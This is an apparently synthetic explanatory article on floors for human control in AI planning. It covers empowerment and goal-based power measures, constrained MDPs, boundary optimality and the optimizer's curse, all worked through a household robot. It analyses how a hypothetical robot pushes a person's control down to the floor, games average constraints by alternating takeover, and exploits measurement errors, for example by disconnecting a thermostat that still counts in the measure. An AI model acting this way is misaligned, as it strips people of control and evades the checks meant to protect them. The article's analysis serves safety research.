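# AI systems that hold people at the minimum permitted level of control

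## What a floor on a person's control is

A floor on a person's control is a rule that an AI system working in that person's surroundings must leave them able to bring about at least a fixed number of different outcomes. The system may pursue its task by whatever plan works best within that limit. Research on assistive robots supplies the formal measures of control that the rule needs. The idea of a hard limit comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to maximize reward while keeping some other quantity, such as damage or energy use, within bounds.

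The worry behind the rule is that automated decisions can gradually take power away from people. Motivated by this worry, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, look for a way to quantify a person's power so that a planning system can use it.

In a household that a robot runs for one person, six yes-or-no choices might come up every day: whether the person or the robot cooks, whether the heating runs in the evening, whether visitors come in, whether the robot stays out of the bedroom, whether the person does the shopping, and whether the chores start early or late. A person who can make all six choices can make the day go in any of 64 ways (2⁶). Each choice the robot takes over halves that number.

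### Counting outcomes in bits

From here on, control means the number of different outcomes a person can reliably bring about, measured in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so 8 outcomes are 3 bits, 32 are 5 bits, and the 64 days above are 6 bits. Bits from independent choices add up, and losing one bit always halves the number of outcomes. Measuring in bits can make losses look smaller than they are. A fall from 5 bits to 3 removes two fifths of the bits but three quarters of the outcomes.

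The best-known formal measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) later applied it to robots that work alongside people. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel whose input is the person's actions and whose output is the later state of the world. It is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information about the actions that the later state can carry. Four buttons with four different effects give 2 bits. If two of the four do the same thing, empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits. If every button gives the same odds of each outcome, it is 0, however many buttons there are. In symbols, empowerment in a state s is the maximum of I(A; S′ | s) over all ways of choosing the actions A. Here S′ is the later state, and I, the mutual information,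 is the uncertainty about S′ minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known.

Because this definition takes a maximum, it measures the influence a person would have if they made the best possible use of their actions, whether or not they would ever do so. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces this maximum with "effective empowerment", the influence that the person's actual behaviour has on later states. This is easier to estimate because an assistant can observe only actual behaviour. The time horizon also matters, and Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead will keep out of a person's way, but it will misjudge a restriction that reduces the person's freedom now and prevents a larger loss years later.

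Heitzig and Potham raise a different objection: channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of the goals a person could attain. Their own measure starts from goals. A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. The AI considers a wide range of such goals and does not guess which of them the person actually holds. For each goal g it estimates a capability C(g) between 0 and 1. This is the chance that the person attains the goal, given how they would act if they wanted it and how the AI and everybody else behave, with a small discount for each step of delay. The capabilities then go into one formula:

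control = log₂ [ C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + C(g₃)^ζ + … ]

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham regard 2 as the natural choice. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain and without delay, each goal adds 1 to the sum, so the person has log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ favours reliability. Suppose the person can attain any of eight goals, but each only nine times in ten. With ζ = 2, each goal counts for 0.81, the sum is 6.48, and the person has about 2.7 bits instead of 3. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses coin tosses to make the same point about an earlier version of the measure. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coins, each of which lands on one of its own two outcomes, there are four possible outcomes, each with a capability of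 one half. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the person has 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome reveals which option the person chose. The goal-based figure seems the better description for somebody who wants one particular outcome.

The measure also allows for people who make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options a robot should offer a person who does not always pick the one they want. Each added option brings one more goal within reach but makes every goal slightly harder to achieve. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β expresses how accurately the person chooses; for β = 3, that means 19 options. A robot that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options indefinitely. Allowing for mistakes makes every figure depend on the AI's model of the person, so errors in that model cause errors in the number of bits.

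### Maximizing control or putting a floor under it

With a measure of the person's control, a designer can write quite different instructions. The simplest is to maximize the task score alone, which measures how well the AI does its job and does not include the person's control. The household robot would then leave the cooking to the person only if that happened to help with the housework. A second instruction is to maximize the person's control. The robot then tries to keep all six matters open, including any that the person would gladly see settled. The instruction discussed here is to maximize the task score subject to a floor, F. The robot looks for the highest-scoring plan among those that leave the person with at least F bits of control.

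Most published work either maximizes the person's control or makes it part of the assistant's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximizes it. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the assistant's reward is the ordinary task reward plus a coefficient times the person's empowerment.

People often want to do things that close off options, and a system that maximizes their options will work against them. This is the first reason to set a floor on control instead of maximizing it. Du and colleagues trained a software copilot to help 20 volunteers land a simulated spacecraft, with a bonus for a rough proxy of control (how widely the craft's final positions varied over random trial flights). Volunteers landed successfully 33 percent of the time with a copilot trained with a small bonus, compared with 17 percent with a copilot trained without one. When the bonus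 was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Maximizing has a second drawback in a home with more than one resident. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that an assistant maximizing one person's empowerment can substantially reduce another person's influence and rewards.

A floor does not solve the first problem by itself. A craft on the ground can reach few other positions, so a high enough floor on reachable positions would also rule out landing. A floor helps only if it is low enough to allow the choices people want to make, or if it exempts losses of control that people choose for themselves.

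Salge and Polani considered the related problem of how a robot should weigh a person's empowerment against its own empowerment and the person's influence over the robot. If the person's empowerment always came first, it would in practice override the other two, because some small gain in it is nearly always available. A weighted sum avoids this, but somebody has to justify the weights. A floor would be a compromise between the two approaches, giving the person's control strict priority up to F bits and no weight beyond that. Salge and Polani did not propose a floor. They write of maximizing or "at least preserving" human empowerment, and they treat safety and compliance as secondary to the robot's main mission, whereas a floor takes priority over the task whenever they conflict.

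Heitzig and Potham come closest to a proposal, in a passing remark. They note that a robot could optimize something else while using their long-term total of human power, which covers everybody affected, as a constraint. The total would then have to stay at or above its starting value, or never decrease at all. They warn that such a problem may have no solution, and go on to analyse robots that pursue human power alone. For example, if the person in the household breaks a leg, the robot may have no plan that keeps their control where it was.

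A limited search found no work that fully specifies a hard floor. A full specification would define the measure of control and the time horizon, and state whether the floor applies at every moment or on average. It would also state whether people may choose to go below the floor, and what the AI should do when every available plan violates it.

### The floor as a limit on cost

Safe reinforcement learning has a standard model for problems of this shape, the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward at every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount on rewards that come later. The constrained version adds a second quantity, the cost,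 and a limit d on its expected total. For a policy π the problem is then:

maximize Reward(π) subject to Cost(π) ≤ d

The limit separates the permitted policies from the forbidden ones, and the reward ranks those that remain.

A cost limit is a ceiling, so a floor on a person's control E has to be written with the sign reversed. Requiring E to be at least 3 bits is the same as requiring −E to be at most −3, so the cost is −E and the limit is −3. Counting the control that the person lacks avoids negative costs. If the most anyone can have is 6 bits, a cost of 6 − E with a limit of 3 gives the same rule.

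When a plan runs over many steps, the floor can apply to the average or to every step. The standard CMDP limits an expected total, which amounts to limiting an average, so it permits stretches below the floor. Ten days at 6 bits followed by ten days at 0 bits average 3 bits a day (ignoring discounting), so this policy would satisfy an average floor of 3 even though the person had no control half the time. A stricter version sets each day's cost to the number of bits by which control falls short of 3, or to zero if there is no shortfall, and limits the total cost to zero. Because a shortfall can never be negative, good days cannot make up for bad ones.

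### The household robot in numbers

The figures for the household are illustrative and come from no measurement. Let E be the person's control in bits, anywhere from 0 to 6, and let every outcome be either certain or out of reach, so that bits and outcomes match exactly. The robot's task score is

score = 100 − 5E

The robot earns its score for punctual meals, clean rooms and low bills, and nobody has told it to reduce the person's control. The formula describes how the housework turns out at each level of control. Late-night cooking disrupts the cleaning and visitors bring in mud, so the robot's score falls by 5 points for each matter the person decides. The score would be 70 if the person decided all six matters and 100 if they decided none.

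At the start, the person has 5 bits of control, which means they can bring about 32 different outcomes. The robot already decides when the chores begin, and the score is 75. The floor is 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. The slack is the gap between the person's control and the floor, which here is 2 bits.

The robot can change E through ordinary actions. It can lower E by ordering the groceries before the person leaves for the shop, or by programming the thermostat so that the evening setting no longer responds to the dial. It can raise E by, for instance, asking each morning when the chores should begin. Suppose for now that it knows E exactly and can bring about any level between 0 and 6. Its problem is then a very small CMDP: maximize 100 − 5E subject to −E ≤ −3. The rule permits the robot to leave the person at 5 bits, raise them to 6, or lower them as far as 3. The robot will choose 3, because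 the objective increases as E falls.

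## Why the best plan lies exactly on the floor

The robot goes down to the floor only because each matter the person decides lowers its score by 5 points. If the person's choices did not lower the score, the robot would have no reason either to remove them or to keep them.

### When control costs the task nothing

Suppose the housework turns out equally well whoever decides, so the score is 100 at every level of control. Then all plans that leave the person 3 bits or more tie. The robot's choice among them depends on something unrelated to the person, such as the order in which its planning software lists the options.

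An accidental choice can still reduce the person's control, because there are more ways to take several matters away than to take none. The six matters can be divided in 42 ways that leave the person at least three. Of these, 20 leave exactly three and only one leaves all six. A robot that picked one of the 42 at random would leave the person with the minimum almost half the time.

Ties like this also break easily. If the robot loses a hundredth of a point for each matter the person decides, its score is 100 − 0.01E, and the best permitted plan leaves the person exactly 3 bits, just as it does when the robot loses 5 points per matter. With a smaller penalty, the robot gains less by reducing the person's control, but a perfect optimizer chooses the higher-scoring plan however small the difference.

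### When control costs the task something

With the original score and no floor, the best plan leaves the person 0 bits and scores 100. With a floor of 3 bits, the best plan leaves them exactly 3 bits and scores 85. The person started with 32 outcomes (5 bits) and now has 8, a loss of 24. The robot has raised its score from 75 to 85 without breaking any rule, so an inspector who checked only whether the floor held would find no violation.

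Raising the floor to 4 bits would reduce the best permitted score to 80, and lowering it to 2 bits would increase the score to 90. Each extra bit of control that the person keeps at the floor therefore lowers the task score by 5 points.

The same number comes out if a payment replaces the floor. Suppose the robot receives λ points for every bit above 3 and forfeits λ points for every bit below. It then maximizes

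100 − 5E + λ(E − 3)

With λ = 4 this simplifies to 88 − E, and the robot still does best by taking everything. With λ = 5 it equals 85 whatever E is, so the robot no longer gains by going below 3 bits. Mathematicians call this value of λ the floor's Lagrange multiplier.

At the best plan, the price of control times the slack is zero, a rule called complementary slackness. If the person has control to spare, moving the floor a little changes nothing, so the price is zero. A positive price therefore means the person has no slack. Both can be zero if the robot's best plan without a floor leaves the person exactly 3 bits. So if the robot can adjust its plan finely, a floor that changes the plan leaves the person with no slack.

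The six matters need not affect the robot's score equally. Suppose the robot loses 12 points if the person decides about visitors, 8 for cooking, 4 for the timing of the chores, 3 for the heating, 2 for the shopping and 1 for the bedroom. The robot then decides about visitors, cooking and the timing of the chores, and leaves the person the other three matters, for a score of 94. Giving the person one more bit, by handing back the timing of the chores, would lower the score by 4 points. The person may well care most about visitors, but a floor that only counts outcomes doesn't protect any particular choice, and the robot first removes the choices that interfere most with its work.

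### The boundary optimality theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result, which they call boundary optimality. Their theorem covers a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, discounted totals, and a free choice among all stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, possibly at random. If at least one policy keeps within the cost limit d, and every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d. The second condition restates the definition of a binding floor.

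The proof mixes two policies. A policy's expected reward and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each action in a given state has a fixed reward and a fixed cost, so both totals are sums weighted by these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, and its expected reward and cost are the same weighted average of their expected rewards and costs.

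Now suppose that a best permitted policy, A, had a cost below d. Let B be a policy that would be best without the limit. B costs more than d. It also earns strictly more than A, because otherwise A would be a permitted policy that was best even without the limit, and the conditions rule that out. Mixing a little of B into A raises the reward. It raises the cost as well, but A has room to spare, so the mixture is permitted as long as B's share is at most

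(d − Cost(A)) / (Cost(B) − Cost(A))

The mixture is then a permitted policy that earns more than A, which contradicts the assumption that A was best.

In the household, A leaves the person their original 5 bits and scores 75, while B is full takeover, which leaves 0 bits and scores 100. With −E as the cost and −3 as the limit, B's share can be at most two fifths. If the robot uses A on three days out of five and B on the other two, the person averages 3 bits and the robot averages 85 points.

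Fan and colleagues regard unused cost budget, which they also call slack, as missed reward, and they designed a learning algorithm that steers towards the limit. That is sensible when the limit concerns something like energy use. When it concerns a person's control, Fan and colleagues' slack is the same quantity as the slack defined here, and the algorithm would gain reward by using up the person's remaining freedom above the floor.

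### What carries over to human control

The theorem applies to the household example because E there is a sum of numbers, one for each day. Formal measures of control are more complicated. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each capability depends on how the robot will act in every state the person might pass through on the way to the goal, and the result is not a plain sum because of the exponent and the logarithm. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the dependence on the robot's actions explicit by restating the measure as a person's power in a state given the robot's policy.

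Mixing two plans can then give a level of control that differs from the average of the two. Suppose one plan leaves the person the cooking, the heating and the visitors, and another leaves them the bedroom, the shopping and the timing of the chores. Each plan gives the person 8 possible days, so each lies exactly on the floor of 3 bits. The robot chooses between the plans by a hidden coin toss. Fifteen different days are possible in all. The person can bring about one of them under either plan, but each of the other 14 under only one plan, which the coin picks half the time. With ζ = 2 the sum is 1 + 14 × ¼ = 4.5, so the person has about 2.2 bits before the coin lands. If control averaged across the plans, they would have 3. The mixture is therefore forbidden even though both plans are permitted, and the arithmetic of the mixing proof does not hold for this measure.

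A weaker, local argument does carry over. Suppose a plan leaves the person some slack, and small changes to it alter control only slightly. If one of those changes raises the task score, the robot can make it and remain above the floor, so the original plan was not the best one. A best plan therefore either lies on the floor or cannot be improved by any small change. The mixing proof rules out isolated peaks of the second kind, but the local argument allows them. A person might keep some slack because every better permitted plan is far from the robot's current one, or because no better permitted plan exists.

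Fan and colleagues also calculate the size of the gain. If a policy uses up a fraction β of its slack, its reward rises by roughly β times the slack times the rate at which reward increases with cost. A household robot that uses half of its 2 bits of slack at 5 points a bit gains 5 points, going from 75 to 80. The gain exists only where changes that raise the cost also tend to raise the reward, and Fan and colleagues note that a policy with slack does not always forgo reward. The calculation works even if costs do not add up over states, but reward and cost must both vary smoothly with the policy, which is plausible for a thermostat setting and less so for a locked door.

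### Unmentioned variables in earlier work

The idea that optimization pushes neglected quantities to extremes is older than the theorem. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

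The word "often" in Russell's remark leaves room for exceptions, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines when they might occur. The remark is likely to hold when the objective pushes a variable to an unusual value, such as the largest possible output of a factory. A system seems to have less reason to disturb anything else when it only has to hit an ordinary target, say 15 units, but it can still gain from control if it loses points for the squared distance from the target. Its expected loss then includes the variance of the output as well as the error in its average, and it can reduce the variance by controlling whatever causes it. The household robot, for example, might have the target of dinner at seven. If the person cooks, dinner is at half past six or half past seven equally often, so the average is right. The robot still gains by taking over the cooking,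 because it can serve dinner at seven every day. Even with a target instead of a maximum, then, leaving people in control can lower the system's score if their choices make the result less predictable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "edge instantiation" for the general pattern, in which the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions and looks strange to the people who set the task. He expected simple patches to fail. If a designer forbids one extreme, for example by setting a floor on control, the best remaining solution is again likely to lie at an edge, possibly one that the prohibition itself created.

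Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values, each with a lower bound. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and score higher.

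Human control is a missing attribute of this kind. Its lower bound is 0 bits without a floor and 3 bits with one, and the proof applies in the same way to both bounds.

The floor can still do a lot of good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and we assume here for illustration that the other two cannot go below 0, diversity and well-being fall to 0 and the total is about 14.1. With a floor of 3 under each of them, they fall to exactly 3 and the total is about 18.8. The floor prevents most of the loss, although the system still leaves both quantities as low as it is allowed to.

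Another theorem in the same work also supports floors. Under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, if some missing attribute can fall low enough. A floor limits how far control can fall, but it does not protect other attributes that the objective leaves out, such as privacy, if the measure of control does not cover them.

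Being at the bound is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". Someone who cares a lot about a clean house and little about who decides what might choose 3 bits. But the robot chooses 3 bits whether or not the person would have.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report an objection that the model covers only objectives that omit some attributes completely. Real objectives may reflect everything people value, but in simplified form. If the household robot's score included the person's weekly rating of its service, losses of control that annoyed the person would lower the score. Theorem 1 would then not apply directly, and the robot's best plan would depend on how closely the ratings tracked the person's control. Cross and colleagues also give a condition under which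 even objectives that depend on every attribute can lead to catastrophe.

### When people stay above the floor

If the task needs a capable person, the robot has its own reason to leave them control. Suppose the person handles the cooking, shopping, heating and visitors better than the robot can, so the robot gains 5 points for each of these it leaves to them, but still loses 5 points each for leaving them the bedroom and the timing of the chores. The robot leaves the person 4 bits whether the floor is at 3 or at 0, so the floor is not binding and lowering it would gain the robot nothing. This protection lasts only while the robot is worse at those four jobs. Once a software update makes it the better cook and shopper, it loses points by leaving those jobs to the person, and the person's control falls to the floor of 3 bits even though the robot's instructions have not changed.

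People can also keep some slack when the available plans are too coarse to land exactly on the floor. If the robot can take over matters only in pairs, the person keeps 0, 2, 4 or 6 bits. The best plan that meets the 3-bit floor then leaves 4 bits and scores 80. The floor is binding, because the robot would leave 0 bits without it, but the person still has 1 bit of slack. The mixing proof assumes that every policy is available, and Fan and colleagues add that its conclusion carries over to a restricted class of policies only if that class contains one as good as the best permitted policy overall. If the floor applies to average control, coarse plans don't preserve the slack, because the robot can leave 2 bits one day and 4 the next, for an average of exactly 3 bits and an average score of 85.

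A weak optimizer may not find the best plan. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer by its power, k. At k = 0, it doesn't change the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and as k grows without limit, it concentrates probability on the outcomes with the highest scores. In one version, the probability of each outcome is proportional to its initial probability times e^(k × score). Suppose the robot starts with equal chances of leaving 3, 4, 5 or 6 bits. At k = 0.1 it leaves exactly 3 bits about 46 percent of the time, and at k = 1 more than 99 percent of the time. A system that often leaves people more control than the floor requires while it is weak can therefore come to leave them only the minimum as it improves.

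Designers can also limit the optimization. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which select an action from the top share of the options instead of always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham limit how strongly their robot maximizes human power, partly because any measure of power will probably miss some aspects of it, and full maximization could push those aspects to undesirable values. For a task robot with a floor, a similar limit would leave people above the floor some of the time but would lower the average task score.

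### The extra trouble with a floor on average control

A floor on the average permits days at 0 bits, but whether the robot gains from them depends on how its score changes with E. With a score of 100 − 5E, it gains nothing, because alternating between days at 0 bits and days at 6 bits gives scores of 100 and 70, which average 85, the same as a steady 3 bits.

However, full takeover may bring an extra benefit. If the person decides nothing, the robot never has to wait for an answer and can run the whole day on a fixed timetable. Suppose this raises the score at 0 bits from 100 to 110 and leaves all other scores unchanged.

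| Plan | Person's control | Average control | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 bits every day | 3 bits | 85 |
| Alternating | 0 bits one day, 6 the next | 3 bits | 90 |

The robot now chooses the alternating plan, under which the person can change nothing on every other day. If the floor applied every day, the robot would have to keep to the steady plan.

The limit in a standard CMDP averages over chance as well as over days. A robot could toss a coin at the start and then permanently either take over or leave everything to the person. Its expected score would be 90 and the person's expected control 3 bits. If a manufacturer sold a thousand such robots, around five hundred households would permanently lose all control, even though every robot would satisfy its floor.

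Heitzig and Potham chose a long-term measure of power that discourages alternation by penalizing uneven power over time. The parameter η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 1, a single person and no discounting, each day at E bits contributes 2^(−E), and the long-term figure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the average contribution. Days of 0 and 6 bits contribute 1 and 1/64, so the alternating plan counts as just under 1 bit, while a steady 3 bits still counts as 3. If the floor of 3 applied to this figure, the steady plan would again be the robot's best, even with the bonus for full takeover.

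### A test for a binding floor

An operator can test whether a person is being held at the floor by raising the floor slightly. The robot must have time to find its best plan again, and nothing else in the household should change meanwhile. In the example, raising the floor from 3 bits to 3.2 raises the person's control by the same amount, so the floor is binding. The score falls from 85 to 84, a loss of 5 points per bit of control.

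Other responses are possible, and the operator needs to look at the score as well as the person's control to interpret them.

| Response to a floor of 3.2 bits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Control rises by 0.2 bits and the score falls | The floor is binding |
| Control rises and the score does not change | Extra control costs the task nothing, and the person was near the floor by accident |
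| Control jumps by more than 0.2 bits and the score falls | The floor is binding, but the robot's plans are coarse |
| Average control rises by less than 0.2 bits | The optimizer is weak and settles on the floor only some of the time |
| Nothing changes | The person already had at least 3.2 bits |

The last response does not prove that the floor has no effect. A robot that takes over matters two at a time leaves the person 4 bits under either floor, but would leave them none without one. The operator can check for this by removing the floor in a simulation and seeing whether control falls. If the floor applies to average control, the operator should also record control on each day. When such a floor rises to 3.2 bits, the alternating robot increases the share of days with full control from 50 to about 53 percent. The average rises by the same amount as the floor, but the person still has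 either 6 bits or none on any given day.

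## How measurement errors put people below the floor

The household robot has so far had an exact measure of the person's control, but a real robot would have to estimate it. When giving the person more control lowers the task score, the best plan leaves them exactly at the floor, so the robot picks a plan that leaves an estimated 3 bits. If that estimate is too high, the person ends up below the floor.

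The error is the estimate minus the true level. In the example, it follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, so about two thirds of the estimates are within 0.3 bits of the true level. The standard deviation is illustrative, like the other figures for the household.

### Half the time by chance

If the estimate is exactly 3 bits and errors are symmetric, the true level is below 3 bits half the time. In those cases the person has about 2.76 bits on average, or slightly under seven outcomes instead of eight.

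The same measurement error would almost never put a person with an estimated 5 bits below the floor. The estimate would have to be more than 2 bits too high, which is nearly seven standard deviations and happens less than once in ten billion estimates. Errors of 0.3 bits matter here only because the robot keeps the person's estimated control at the minimum.

Engineers meet the same problem when they optimize a design up to its limits. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, maximized how long a telecommunication satellite can hold its orbit, subject to limits on launch mass, propellant and the time taken to reach orbit. They first found the best design as if every quantity were known exactly. Then they let 18 quantities, including thruster efficiency, vary at random and simulated the design 10,000 times.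 The design had reached two of the limits, and it violated them in 50.45 and 50.30 percent of the simulations.

More precise measurement makes the shortfall smaller but no less frequent. With a standard deviation of 0.03 bits, the person would still be below the floor half the time, though only by about 0.02 bits on average. Similarly, *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that when decisions are based on samples, the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows. An inspector who only counted violations would therefore see no benefit from a better instrument, so inspectors should also record the size of each violation.

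### Plans that pass by mistake

A robot that searches through many plans is more likely to put people below the floor than one that measures a single plan. It looks for plans that score well and appear to leave people at least 3 bits of control, so it can choose a forbidden plan because it overestimated how much control that plan leaves.

A plan that actually leaves the person 2.5 bits scores 87.5, compared with 85 for a plan that leaves exactly 3, so the robot will prefer the first plan if it passes. It passes if the estimate is at least 0.5 bits too high, which happens 4.8 percent of the time. If the robot has 10 such plans with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is 39 percent, rising to 99 percent with 100 plans.

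| True control | One plan passes | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 bits | 16% | 82% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 2.5 bits | 4.8% | 39% | 99% | almost certain |
| 2.0 bits | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 35% |

The robot can put people below the floor just by choosing the highest-scoring plan that passes, even if it isn't looking for errors. A more thorough search finds better plans but also worse violations.

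How often a plan falls below the floor also depends on the mix of available plans. Suppose most of the efficient ways of running the household leave the person little control, and the true levels of control under the candidate plans are also normally distributed, with a mean of 2 bits and a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan with an estimate of exactly 3 bits then leaves the person about 2.7 bits on average and is below the floor about 85 percent of the time. The figure of one half assumes that plans slightly below the floor are no more common than plans slightly above it.

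*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for ordinary decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, because the analyst is more likely to pick an option they have overestimated. With three options of equal true value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

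The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 standard deviations for a separation of 1, instead of the article's 0.22. The disappointment also grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations for 30 options, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

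A floor makes the problem worse in one respect. In Smith and Winkler's setting, a better option is more likely to be chosen, so the analyst often makes the right choice despite the disappointment (92 percent of the time when the separation is 2). Under a floor, plans that actually leave the person less control score higher, so among the plans that pass, the robot tends to pick those for which it has most overestimated the person's control.

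Research on optimization under uncertainty has found this pattern in constraints as well as in values. A chance constraint requires a plan to stay within a limit in, for example, 99 percent of possible situations. A common method, sample average approximation, checks the plan against a random sample of those situations. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) reports that this method finds plans with high objective values that often violate the true constraint. For a 99 percent requirement, it takes thousands of sampled situations to tell plans that barely meet the constraint from plans that barely miss it.

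*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* also compares every solution with the best one that any method found within the constraint. A solution that violates the constraint can therefore appear better than that best solution. In the household, no plan that actually keeps the person at or above the floor scores more than 85, so a score of 87.5 is evidence that the robot has overestimated the person's control. An operator can use this evidence only if they know the best permitted score, and for most real tasks they won't.

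Violations are not inevitable, since *On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions* (2019) derives conditions under which solutions based on sampled constraints also satisfy the true ones. But its argument relies on convexity, which roughly means that a blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. This can fail for human control, as in the earlier example of the hidden coin toss between two household plans.

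The figures of 39 and 99 percent assume that the errors are independent. If every plan shares the same error, perhaps because the robot overestimates how well the person copes with the thermostat, the oven and everything else, then the 100 plans that leave 2.5 bits either all pass or all fail. The probability that at least one passes then stays at 4.8 percent however many plans the robot considers. If half of the error variance is common to all the plans, at least one of the 100 passes about 55 percent of the time.

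Shared errors make a long search less harmful in a single household, but they can harm many households at once. If a manufacturer installs the same faulty model in a thousand homes, the robots may leave people in all of them below the floor at the same time.

Errors can also be more common in high-scoring plans, and then the robot doesn't need luck to find one. Suppose its measure still counts the thermostat dial as a choice after the robot has disconnected it. Disconnecting the dial then raises a plan's score without reducing measured control, so any reasonable search will find a plan that does this.

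### The downward ratchet

A robot that measures the person's control every week can make a new error every week. Suppose it removes any apparent surplus above 3 bits and cannot give back what it has taken. In a household, for example, friends may stop calling after the robot has turned them away a few times, and a person who sold their car when the robot took over the shopping may be unable to afford another.

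The person starts with 5 bits. In the first week the error is +0.2, so the estimate is 5.2 and the robot removes 2.2 bits, which leaves 2.8. In the second week the error is −0.1, so the estimate is 2.7 and the robot finds no surplus to remove. In the third week the error is +0.5, so the estimate is 3.3 and the robot removes another 0.3 bits, which leaves 2.5.

If the person's true level of control is E and this week's error is e, the robot's estimate is E + e. When the estimate exceeds 3, the robot removes E + e − 3, which leaves the person with 3 − e. Otherwise, it removes nothing. The person's control after any number of weeks is therefore 3 minus the largest error so far.

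| Weeks | Average largest error | Average control | Outcomes at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 3.0 bits | 8 |
| 4 | 0.3 bits | 2.7 bits | 6.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 5.7 |
| 52 | 0.7 bits | 2.3 bits | 5 |
| 520 | 0.9 bits | 2.1 bits | 4.2 |

After a year, the person has about five outcomes instead of the eight that the floor was meant to guarantee. The decline slows because new largest errors become rarer; in week 52, the probability of one is 1 in 52. On average, the robot removes control in four or five weeks of the first year, so an inspector who visited in a random week would probably not see it remove any.

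The robot's records would still contain evidence of the loss. Once the person has 2.3 bits, later estimates average 2.3, because new errors are as often negative as positive. An operator who read only the estimates the robot acted on would see surpluses, but the average of all recent estimates would show that the person was below the floor.

Control ratchets downward only if losses are permanent and the measurement error changes from week to week. If the robot can return control, it brings the estimate back to 3 every week, and the true level moves up and down around 3. The person is still below the floor half the time, but their control does not decline from year to year. If the error is the same every week, all of the loss happens in the first week.

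The robot could also average all its past estimates, after adjusting for the control it had removed between them. The person's expected loss would then stay below a quarter of a bit, however many weeks passed. This works only if the robot knows how much control each of its actions removed and the person has not changed in the meantime.

### Where the errors come from

Random noise is usually the easiest source of error to reduce. A measure based on goals needs a list of goals, and the number of bits depends on how finely that list divides the world. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal on the list. They suggest deriving the goals from what large language models have learned about human goals, so that the AI needs little data about any particular person.

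For example, the list might include a choice between two identical mops. The person can choose freely and the choice does not lower the robot's score, so it adds 1 bit to the measured level. The robot can then leave the person the mops, the heating and the bedroom, take over everything else, and report 3 bits. Its score rises from 85 to 90, but if the mops do not count, the person has only 2 bits, or four outcomes. Whether they should count depends on what the floor is for, which cannot be decided by a formula.

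Omitting a goal from the list lowers the estimate instead. A person who decides about visitors and three other matters has 4 bits of control, but the estimate is 3 if the list leaves out visitors. The omission still harms them, because the robot can turn away every visitor without lowering the estimate.

The second source of error is the robot's model of how the person behaves. Suppose the robot assumes the person attains any goal 95 percent of the time, but the true figure is 80 percent. With ζ = 2, the goal-based estimate is too high by 2 × log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 0.5 bits, regardless of how many goals are on the list. A robot that aimed for 3 bits would leave the person with about 2.5. Collecting more data would not correct the error if the robot kept the same assumption.

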